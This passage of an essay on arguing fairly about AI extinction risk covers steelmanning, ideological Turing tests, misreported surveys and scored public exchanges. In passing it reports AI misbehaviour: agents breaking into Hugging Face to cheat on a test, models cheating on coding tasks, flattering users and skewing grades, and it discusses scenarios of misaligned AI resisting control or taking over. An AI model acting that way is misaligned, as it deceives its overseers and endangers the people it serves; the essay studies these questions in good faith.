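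He quotes two people whose arguments others have often steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the essays that the sceptics read in the 2023 collaboration, said that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky complained that the supposedly improved argument is usually weaker than the real one.

A sceptic who finds the idea of AI with its own goals absurd might steelman MIRI as warning that terrorists could misuse AI. That is a reasonable worry, but answering it doesn't address MIRI's argument. A worried researcher might similarly steelman LeCun as saying that superintelligence is a century away, when his argument is that people will be able to control it.

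Improving an argument can also be unfair to its critics. Aikin and Casey call this the iron man. Their example is a 2012 television interview in which the Republican congressman Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes, which the interviewer knew was false. A blogger then defended Cantor with the different and much more defensible claim that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's years in office, and accused the interviewer of dishonesty. Something similar happens if a researcher predicts that AI will kill everyone by 2030 and a supporter explains that the researcher only meant the risk is serious. Anyone who criticised the date then appears to have attacked a straw man.

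*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a reply to Bensinger, defends steelmanning by comparing it to programming. When a colleague suggests a flawed improvement to your code, you fix the suggestion and use it. If you only pointed out the flaw, you would learn nothing. On this view, it matters whether the claim is true, and the other person's exact reasons are often irrelevant.

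According to a comment on Bensinger's post, sceptics of AI risk who stopped reading early may have noticed something important but expressed it badly, and a worried researcher could learn by repairing their objections.

I think this is a good reason to look for better arguments, but not to attribute them to someone who hasn't made them. Even Yudkowsky accepts a steelman if the speaker says that it is one. For example, a writer could say, "LeCun doesn't argue this, but there is a stronger reason to expect gradual progress," which gives readers the better argument without misinforming them about LeCun.

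### Rapoport's rules and the ideological Turing test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended four rules for critics, which he credited to the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport. Steele, in *Use Rapoport’s Rules for Better Conversations and Disagreements*, quotes them in full. In short, a critic should:

1. restate the other person's position so well that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way"
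2. list any points of agreement, especially unusual ones
3. mention anything they have learned from the other person
4. only then begin to criticise.

Dennett, in *Follow Rapoport's Rules*, admits that critics can't always get thanks from the person whose view they restate, and should treat it as a goal. The rules also depend on that person's reaction, and some people will never thank a critic, while others will accept any summary that flatters them.

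An ideological Turing test removes this problem by hiding who wrote what. It adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human, by having a person try to pass for a believer in a view they reject. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in *The Ideological Turing Test* (2011), after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan suggested putting himself in a chat room with five liberal social scientists, letting liberal readers question all six for an hour, and having the readers vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among libertarians.

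In an ideological Turing test, the judges mustn't know the writers' real views. When the libertarian law professor Ilya Somin tried writing as a liberal, more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test*, Somin (2011) attributes this partly to readers already knowing he was a libertarian. Caplan adds that the people compared should be similar, so a test on AI risk should match a leading alignment researcher with a leading sceptic rather than a random critic on social media.

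### Could each side pass?

Two large experiments suggest that ordinary people can pass easy versions of the test. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people for three reasons on each side of Brexit, Covid vaccination or veganism. Other people rated how much they agreed with each reason without knowing who had written it. A reason passed if people who held the view agreed with it about as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. About 54% of the reasons passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism, with little difference between the two sides of each dispute.

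People who said they often read about the topic, or discussed it with opponents, did no better. But the researchers removed sarcasm and insults before the rating, so someone who couldn't describe the other side without sneering could still pass.

*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports an American experiment in which 902 people wrote at least 100 words about why they were a Democrat or a Republican. About half of them were pretending. The 746 readers who tried to identify the pretenders did no better than chance. A computer model classified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the fake statements did differ from the real ones in ways that the readers missed.

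Nobody could ask questions in either experiment. Most sceptics could easily write a hundred words on why AI is dangerous, but they might struggle if someone asked why a system whose objective is to obey wouldn't simply obey. The arguments about AI are also less familiar than party politics, even to many AI experts.

Nobody seems to have run a blind test on AI extinction risk. The closest evidence comes from the 2023 collaboration, where both groups summarised each other's main arguments fairly well. But they had spent eight weeks talking to each other, and no judge had to tell their summaries from ones written by people who held the view.

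A proper test could use twenty people from each side, matched by profession. Each would answer the same questions twice, once sincerely and once as a member of the other side, and then reply to follow-up questions. They would need supervision, because a chatbot can now write a plausible answer for either side. Editors could remove jargon and verbal habits, since understanding someone's reasoning doesn't require imitating their style. Judges who hold the view expressed in each set of answers would then mark the set as genuine or fake.

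The score should compare imitations with genuine answers, because judges will reject some genuine answers too. Suppose concerned judges accept 75% of genuine answers from their own side and 70% of the sceptics' imitations, while sceptical judges accept 75% of genuine answers from their own side and 45% of the concerned side's imitations. The sceptics have done much better, with a gap of 5 points compared with 30 for the concerned side. With 100 independent judgements of each kind, a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance, but a 30-point gap almost certainly couldn't.

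Brand and colleagues asked judges only whether they agreed with an answer. That test would work badly for the AI risk debate, because almost anyone can agree that "powerful AI could be dangerous, so we should be careful", even if the person who wrote it doesn't understand the dispute.

Caplan thinks that if people can explain a position correctly and still reject it, the position is less likely to be true. This is weak evidence at best, since they may have rejected it for bad reasons. Testing whether critics can explain a position is more useful for finding out whose criticism addresses what its supporters believe.

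### Each side's case in its own terms

Many people on the concerned side could probably accept this summary:

> Companies are racing to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. They can't program its goals directly, and they can't reliably test whether a system shares our aims or only behaves well while we are watching. AI agents already break rules to finish tasks. A far more capable system with the wrong aims could take control, and then nobody could correct the mistake. People may still prevent this, but only with more caution than companies and governments have shown. Someone can think a 10% chance of disaster is far too high without being certain that disaster will happen.

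Many sceptics could probably accept this one:

> AI may become extremely powerful, and some of the harm it does will be serious. But human extinction would require many things to go wrong. An AI would have to acquire harmful aims, avoid detection, defeat everyone who tried to stop it, and reach people in every part of the world. Progress will probably be gradual enough for people to learn from failures, as they have with other dangerous technologies. The case for extinction is mostly theoretical, and detailed theories about the distant future are usually wrong. Even a small risk justifies research and testing, but not giving up most of what AI could offer.

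People often distort the concerned position by saying that it requires AI to become conscious or hate us, that everyone who holds it is certain of doom, or that it is a marketing campaign. They distort the sceptical position by saying that it depends on AI staying weak, or that sceptics haven't read the arguments or think nothing bad will happen.

Neither paragraph represents everyone on its side. MIRI's leaders would find the first too mild, because they put the risk above 90% if governments don't intervene. The second leaves out people who think nobody can estimate the risk.

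### Reporting what a group thinks

A writer who has the data and no wish to mislead can still misstate a group's views. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its LEAP panel and wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world in 2030 would best match the "rapid" scenario. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed that the survey hadn't asked for that probability, and titotal explained why the error mattered in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

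The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best match at the end of 2030. This is a forecast of a vote share, and it can be very different from a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability of *p*. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The vote share they should forecast is:

90% × *p* + 20% × (1 − *p*)

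If their answer is 23%, *p* is only about 4%. It would be 23% if they expected the whole panel to judge correctly.

The institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". The new wording matches the question, but some participants had probably misread the question too, and one superforecaster admitted he had, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures. The institute defended the format because a vote can be counted in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast progress was. Titotal proposes asking for the expert's own probability as well.

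Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030. Someone who expects less than that can still choose "slow" as the closest match, but a reader who sees only the label won't know how much progress it assumes.

Another dispute was over the word "bullish". In February 2026 the institute's blog called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress". Superforecasters, experts and members of the public had been asked when AI would beat ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, and their median answers were 2028, 2030 and 2033 respectively. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that many of those who gave an early date thought beating the test wouldn't mean much, because its human score dates from 2024, many questions suit machines, and one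 AI system might win by luck if enough enter.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to play down automated replacements. Its complaint is still partly right. The summary's dates were accurate, but the phrase "bullish on automated forecasting" makes an answer about one test sound like a view of the whole field. The blog also said that people disagreed about the significance of the result, so the summary was less one-sided than the complaint suggests. None of this was about extinction, and "bullish" did not mean relaxed about AI risk.

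People often misreport the AI Impacts survey in a more serious way. On TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, Aaron Scher of MIRI said that the median AI researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if development continues. But the survey's question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which includes futures where everyone survives but people lose control for good. Nor did it ask researchers to assume that development continues. The survey didn't ask about extinction separately, so nobody can tell from the 10% how likely these researchers think extinction is.

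A sceptic could misuse the same figure by saying that researchers are 90% sure AI will turn out fine. But the other 90% includes wars, pandemics and anything else short of permanent disaster. An accurate version is hardly longer than Scher's: "The median researcher who answered saw a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power."

### When equal space misleads

For years, some news programmes gave people who denied climate change as much time as climate scientists, which made a lopsided dispute look even. Neither side of the extinction risk debate has a consensus behind it, so equal time is more likely to hide the views in between. If a programme invites Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99.99%, and someone who puts it near zero, viewers may think experts are split between these extremes. But half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave answers between about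 1% and 25%.

Giving both sides equal space is also wrong when one side has already established its claim. Both sides deserve a hearing on whether people could regain control of a superintelligence, but a report doesn't need someone to deny that AI agents broke into Hugging Face, because that is not in dispute.

Balance can also fail when the two speakers answer different questions. TVW followed Scher's warning with a remark by LeCun that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI. He may be right, but his remark gives viewers no reason to reject the 10% figure.

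To show a spread of opinion, a writer can give the median, the lower and upper quartiles, the number of people who refused to estimate, and the exact question. These don't show how unsure each person is. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, about half the variation in its experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Asking each expert for a range as well as a best guess would show both the disagreement and the uncertainty.

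The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Bengio and written by more than a hundred experts, mostly describes disagreements in words rather than numbers. It describes a range of views on loss of control, from experts who consider it implausible to those who think it likely or severe enough to deserve serious attention. People on both sides could recognise their views in this description. But "some experts" could mean three people or half the field, so such wording works best next to survey figures.

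### Labels

"Doomer" suggests someone who has given up, which is a poor description of people campaigning for an international halt. "Denier" is familiar from the climate dispute and implies that a sceptic is rejecting overwhelming evidence. "Accelerationist" fits people who want AI to develop faster, which many sceptics about extinction don't want.

Milder labels such as "sceptic" can mislead too. The word poorly describes people in the 2023 study who regarded a 1% risk as unacceptably high. It would be false to write in a headline that they "dismiss" the danger, even if their estimate is a twentieth of someone else's.

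The safest label for someone is one they use for themselves. If they don't use one, a writer can give their estimate of the risk and the policy they support, as in "puts the risk at 1% and wants mandatory safety tests".

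## The criteria applied to public exchanges of 2025 and 2026

The seven tests for whether someone answers counterarguments are harder to apply to real writing than to invented examples, because a real author may pass a test in one paragraph and fail it in the next. Each score applies to a single text, not to everyone on the author's side.

### "AI 2027" against "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. Two weeks later, by coincidence, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. The columnist Ezra Klein presented the two as competing views of the coming years, according to Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*.

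That summer AI Futures Project published the *AI 2027* team's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which criticised six claims from the rival essay. Narayanan and Kapoor, who credit the critique to Alexander, replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

| Test | AI Futures Project | *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the strongest objection | Passes: argues at length against slow adoption, which is central to the essay | Mostly fails: gives only a few sentences to AI that improves itself |
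| Replies to what was said | Mixed: quotes long passages but misses a premise | Mixed: answers some points and declines "a point-by-point response" |
| Concedes specific points | Passes: people may already be near the limit of forecasting skill | Passes: the essay should have said more about self-improving AI |
| Says what would change the authors' minds | Mixed: expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, but doesn't say what follows if it doesn't | Mixed: the thesis is "more likely" wrong if AI improves itself |
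| Separates the claim from motives | Passes: "honorable foils" | Passes: "a good-faith effort at dialogue" |
| Keeps the claim fixed | Passes | Debatable |
| Corrects errors publicly | Nothing to score | Passes: "We now realize that we were wrong" about why AI adoption feels so fast |

Narayanan and Kapoor had found in their essay that organisations making serious decisions about people, such as who is likely to reoffend, mostly still use statistical methods that are decades old. Alexander replied that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answered only the weaker half of this argument, the study. They responded that such figures mix serious uses with mundane ones, and cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion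 on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Their answer is relevant, but it relies on a different survey and doesn't explain the 76%.

Alexander's stronger point was that AI companies are good at using AI, face little regulation, and can immediately use new models in their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving an AI's technical design can't remove the "external bottlenecks" to building and deploying powerful systems. But Alexander had already argued that a superintelligence could remove some of them, for instance by getting bureaucracies to cut red tape, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't answer that argument in the guide.

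Kapoor and Narayanan came somewhat closer in May 2026, in an essay responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but not their view of risks. They set out where he agrees and disagrees before replying. They also grant that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from an attacker, who doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. However, they were discussing people who misuse AI, so the point about AI companies' own research still stands.

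Alexander missed a premise of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. He objects that evolution on the savanna didn't select for the best possible forecasting. But they devote a section of their essay to arguing that tools and training, rather than biology, set the limits of human ability. A fair reader could give him partial credit, because he mentions that they allowed for teams and software.

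In their clarification, Narayanan and Kapoor add that advances in AI will also improve the human side of the comparison. But if the human team can use the latest AI, hardly any result would show that AI had outperformed people. The prediction is testable only if people are limited to the "simple automated tools" that the original essay mentions.

The two sides also disagree about how fast machines can learn. The essay points out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because safety limits how quickly they can gain experience. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the real obstacle is that AI needs too much data, which could change. One reader who mostly agrees with him objected that people may learn such skills quickly because they already have the balance and coordination they require. The guide doesn't address the argument.

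The sixth test is a close call for Narayanan and Kapoor. They describe their thesis as "a very weak claim", roughly that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. In the same guide they also make strong claims, calling superintelligence "incoherent or impossible", depending on the definition, and saying that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. A critic could call this a motte-and-bailey. But they make the weak and strong claims together and don't withdraw either under pressure, so a pass seems fairer.

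Alexander accuses them of attacking a straw man, saying that safety groups don't want to ban open-source AI while leaving companies alone. But the passage he quotes says only that restricting who can have AI might concentrate the market. He does better when he guesses that they expect the next great change in 50 to 100 years, because he labels this a guess and explains how he reached it.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they expected both sides to keep talking past each other. They offered moderated conversations instead, a format they had already tried eight to ten times. What they did next supports their explanation for declining, although a strict reader could call the refusal evasive.

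### What the two teams agreed on

In November 2025, members of both teams published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen took part for *AI 2027*, but Alexander did not. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best people, and faster and more cheaply.

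| Both teams agree | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology until strong AGI | Whether it stops being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether companies can build it without long experience in the real world |
| AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much that says about real jobs |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI probably won't exist before then | Whether fixing those failures takes about ten years or much longer |
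| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | How much more it could matter |
| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls could hold a superhuman AI |
| Today's AI should not control critical systems | Whether people might safely hand over control later |
| Developers should be open about safety and accept independent audits | None stated |
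| Governments need more expertise on AI | None stated |
| It is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy | None stated |
| Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether AI research by AIs would cause such progress |

The sixth agreement also corrects how Alexander read Narayanan and Kapoor in his earlier critique. He had taken them to suggest that policymakers shouldn't focus on speculative risks such as misaligned AI, though he admitted that they made no explicit recommendation. In the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor support alignment research and agree that nobody should give an AI enough power to cause a catastrophe if it turns out to be misaligned.

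The teams did not name an observation that would decide between their views. In July 2025 some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. If both sides give an event in 2028 about the same probability, seeing it happen can't favour either view. They said they were working on metrics that could show earlier which future is coming.

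Both sides said things that could count against them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within the next decade would mean their view had failed or stopped being useful. They also expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. On the other side, Kokotajlo moved his median date for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen from 2031 to 2033. They print the old dates beside the new ones, so they clearly meet the criterion of correcting errors publicly.

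Both commitments leave some room to avoid admitting error. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the guide that people won't necessarily know whether AGI exists even after someone has built it. And someone whose median is 2030 gives even odds to a later date, so a miss in 2030 wouldn't by itself prove the forecast wrong.

One of the joint predictions already looks wrong. Both teams said in the statement that AI before strong AGI wouldn't be able to operate on its own for long periods. Six months later, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't released the code. But they acknowledged mounting evidence that agents could work for very long periods on certain tasks. They were fair to concede this inconvenient evidence,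 but they didn't mention that it conflicts with the statement they had signed in November.

The *AI 2027* team also compares its scenario with what has happened. A writer on the blog Second Thoughts reported that, by the team's own estimate, AI companies' revenue was 80% of what the scenario predicted, but "uplift" (the boost AI gives to people's work) was only 17%. The same writer quoted a team member admitting that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared. The team member replied that the admission was about a different scenario, from 2021. The team deserves credit for publishing the 17% figure, and the misplaced quotation shows why it's worth checking which forecast a concession refers to.

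### The reception of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, along with an online supplement that answers common objections. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, is perhaps the most sweeping criticism. They argue that nobody can test a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems.

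Barnett and colleagues did look for the other side's best evidence. They thought the book's main chapter on misalignment relied on fiction, so they turned to the supplement, which lists six kinds of bad behaviour by real AI systems. These include cheating on coding tasks, flattering users and, in the chatbot Grok's case, calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say the list fits a theory of "alien drives" much better than the view that it's easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is recognisably human and also rare.

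This is a good objection to the word "alien", but a weaker one to the danger, because a superhuman AI with the drives of a human cheat or blackmailer could still do enormous harm. The "human drives" theory is also as hard to test as the theory it is meant to replace. People have misbehaved in so many ways that almost any misbehaviour by an AI will look human. Both theories can explain the agents that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Barnett and colleagues don't say what AI behaviour would make them accept the other theory, so they fail the standard they apply to Yudkowsky and Soares.

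Whether a theory is testable also depends on which rival you compare it with. If making AIs nice were easy, serious misbehaviour should become rare and stay rare as companies train against it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to keep coming back in new forms. But Barnett and colleagues also expect misbehaviour and think engineers will keep fixing it. Both sides expect similar things until AI is much more powerful, so the complaint about missing evidence applies to both.

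Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to new evidence after the fact, but they don't quote any earlier predictions, so a reader can't check this from the essay. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion, at least, hasn't changed much. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes an April 2022 post in which a co-founder of MIRI called it "obvious" that humanity wouldn't solve alignment.

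Barnett and colleagues' best argument is about evolution. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain very little of what a brain ends up knowing, while AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They therefore think training is more like upbringing than evolution. In their example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. The argument addresses the book's central analogy and deserves an answer. But the example is less reassuring than it seems, because medieval Europeans condemned lending at interest and still found many ways around the ban.

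They call the book's method "theology". The label is rude, but they explain what they mean by it and say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares as religious leaders, so they pass the test on motives. Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to have published a reply, but someone else has. *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reprints the essay with objections inserted into the text, so readers can compare each objection with the words it is meant to answer.

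### Do people get only one try?

Yudkowsky and Soares say people get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for *Asterisk* magazine, objected that this depends on "FOOM", a very sudden leap in ability. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of the book, disputed this. Collier replied that she had used the most extreme version of the claim, which she now agreed was "not accurate". She still thinks the book's scenario makes no sense without a radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it.

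This is among the clearest concessions in these exchanges, because she says which words were wrong and which objection she still stands by. A stricter reader might want the correction in the magazine too, since fewer people will read a comment. Her critic usefully opens *Contra Collier on IABIED* by recommending two other reviews, by Scott Alexander and Peter Wildeford, as better examples of disagreement with the book.

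Barnett and colleagues take the objection further. They expect AIs to pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world. They suggest that Microsoft is already in that position, because nobody can simply switch it off but it also couldn't wipe out humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered a version of this in the supplement. They ask readers to imagine trying to enslave unfriendly dragons. Whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly wouldn't matter much, because once fully grown they would "look at each other and nod" and then roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues reply that we know nothing about how dragons grow up, because there aren't any, but we know language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI released each one, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

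The exchange seems to end there, with each side having assumed what it needed to show. In the dragon example, the dragons stay unfriendly whatever their owners learn. The GPT example supports Barnett and colleagues only if fixes for weak systems also work on strong ones. Researchers could partly test this second assumption by applying the same safety training to successive generations of models. If it kept working as abilities rose, that would favour Barnett and colleagues, but if it needed a new repair each time, Yudkowsky and Soares's worry would look more reasonable.

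### How sure can anyone be?

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote that he was "disappointed" in the book. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that it is hard to be more than 90% sure of every claim needed for a good outcome, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10% chance and that he was not arguing against one.

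He is right about that, because showing that the risk is at least 10% doesn't defend MIRI's figure of more than 90%. A 10% risk may still be a good reason for drastic action, so a reader who cares mainly about policy could give the critic a higher score. MacAskill admits that someone could consistently believe the risk is 10% and still think only a worldwide halt would reduce it, but says he knows nobody who does.

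The same reasoning weakens the book's own conclusion. If governments do nothing, the argument for extinction still depends on its other four premises. Someone who gave each premise a 97% probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together a probability of 0.97⁴, or about 89%. Being 90% sure of a series of alarming claims should be as hard as being 90% sure of a series of reassuring ones, unless there are other routes to disaster.

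The critic did worse at describing MacAskill's position. MacAskill denied believing that things will be "totally fine" as long as current trends hold. He also denied putting all humanity's eggs in one basket, since he favours trying many approaches at once, and he thought the book came closer to relying on one. Elsewhere in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the critic called him "unvirtuously cagey or spin-y", a comment on his character rather than his argument. MacAskill replied that he hadn't meant to be, and pointed to places where he had stated his views. A reader who knew only the review might still fairly complain about having to look elsewhere for them.

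### Reviewers who gave ground

Some of the fairest writing about the book came from people who disagreed with it. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* originally argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never show why a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer reposted it, he began with new evidence against his own objection. Anthropic had asked AI models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would lead to the author's punishment, and 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would.

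Including the experiment easily passes the last test, since few readers would have known about it if he had left it out. The evidence is mixed. The models seem to have had some goal other than grading accurately, as the book's argument would suggest, but their behavior looks merciful.

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, another reviewer calls the first two parts of the book the best available introduction to misalignment for a general audience. He still isn't persuaded, because he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave out crucial counterarguments. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* identifies him as Buck and explains that he expects the world to change in important ways before anyone builds superintelligence. Unlike many reviewers, he separates how well the book explains its argument from whether the argument is true.

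Transformer's *Book Review* complains that the book can't explain why people keep monkeys around when we might be better off without them. The question is reasonable, but the review should have considered the fairly obvious answer that people have driven many other species to extinction without meaning to. The reviewer gives more weight to the book's style, which he found smug. That may affect how many people the book persuades, but it doesn't affect whether the book is right.

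Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* deals well with motives. Alexander says that MIRI and its more moderate allies both believe what they say, and that each also thinks its message is better public relations. He therefore gives readers no reason to dismiss either message as a mere tactic.

### The argument over Jacob Coxon

When Coxon left Anthropic and warned of extinction, he admitted that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". This concession matters because sceptics most often ask how extinction would happen. But it doesn't answer them, so he fails the test of addressing the strongest objection. A sympathetic reader could point to MIRI's chess analogy, but Coxon could still have described one step, such as how an AI might get hold of a laboratory.

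Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, the security researcher who advises OpenAI, called such arguments "sci-fi". This fails as a reply because a scenario can resemble science fiction and still come true, and the word doesn't identify a step that couldn't happen. But he may well have given the reporter reasons that never reached print. A few quoted words are enough to assess his remark but not how he handles counterarguments in general, and the same is true of Coxon.

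The RAND report on routes to extinction, published the year before, is a much better reply to Coxon than "sci-fi" is. Its researchers pass the test of saying in advance what could change their minds, because they did so for their conclusion about nuclear weapons. This gives people who share Coxon's worry something definite to argue with.

Gary Marcus, who defended Coxon personally while rejecting his claim about extinction, passes the test on motives more clearly than anyone else.

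Evan Hubinger backed Coxon with a precise claim, that the risk of extinction within ten years is above 10%, but it will be hard to learn much from the outcome. Suppose someone is evenly split between Hubinger's 10% and a risk close to zero. If everyone is still alive in 2036, their confidence in Hubinger's view should fall only from 50% to 47%.

Other supporters made different claims. Paul Christiano warned of a loss of control, not extinction. He passes the test of keeping his claim fixed, regardless of the headline his words appeared under. The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society's president answered the charge of industry hype but not the doubts about extinction.

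### Why three exchanges cannot rank the sides

Adding up the passes and failures wouldn't show which side won, because the sides weren't the same in each exchange. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. MacAskill, by contrast, wrote in his first book that preventing near-term catastrophes was a top priority, and Buck happily recommends *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to newcomers. A point for MacAskill or Buck against Yudkowsky and Soares therefore doesn't support the view that AI is safe.

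Three exchanges are also far too few to show which side argues better. If the better side had a 60% chance of winning each exchange, it would still lose at least two of the three about 35% of the time. The true figure may well be higher, because the same few people appear repeatedly. Alexander, for instance, wrote the critique in one exchange and a book review in another.

These disputes also became well known partly because the participants enjoy arguing in public. Most researchers on both sides have never written a reply to anyone. The texts also differ greatly in length, and someone who writes ten thousand words has far more chances to concede or misread a point than someone quoted briefly in a newspaper.

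A fairer comparison would list all the substantial exchanges from a given year, pick thirty at random before anyone had read them, and have people from both sides score each text separately. Disagreements between the scorers would show how much the result depended on who was judging. Even then, the result would only show which side argued better that year, and the side that argues better can still be wrong. Kelvin argued better than the geologists about the age of the Earth for decades, but his estimates were far too low.
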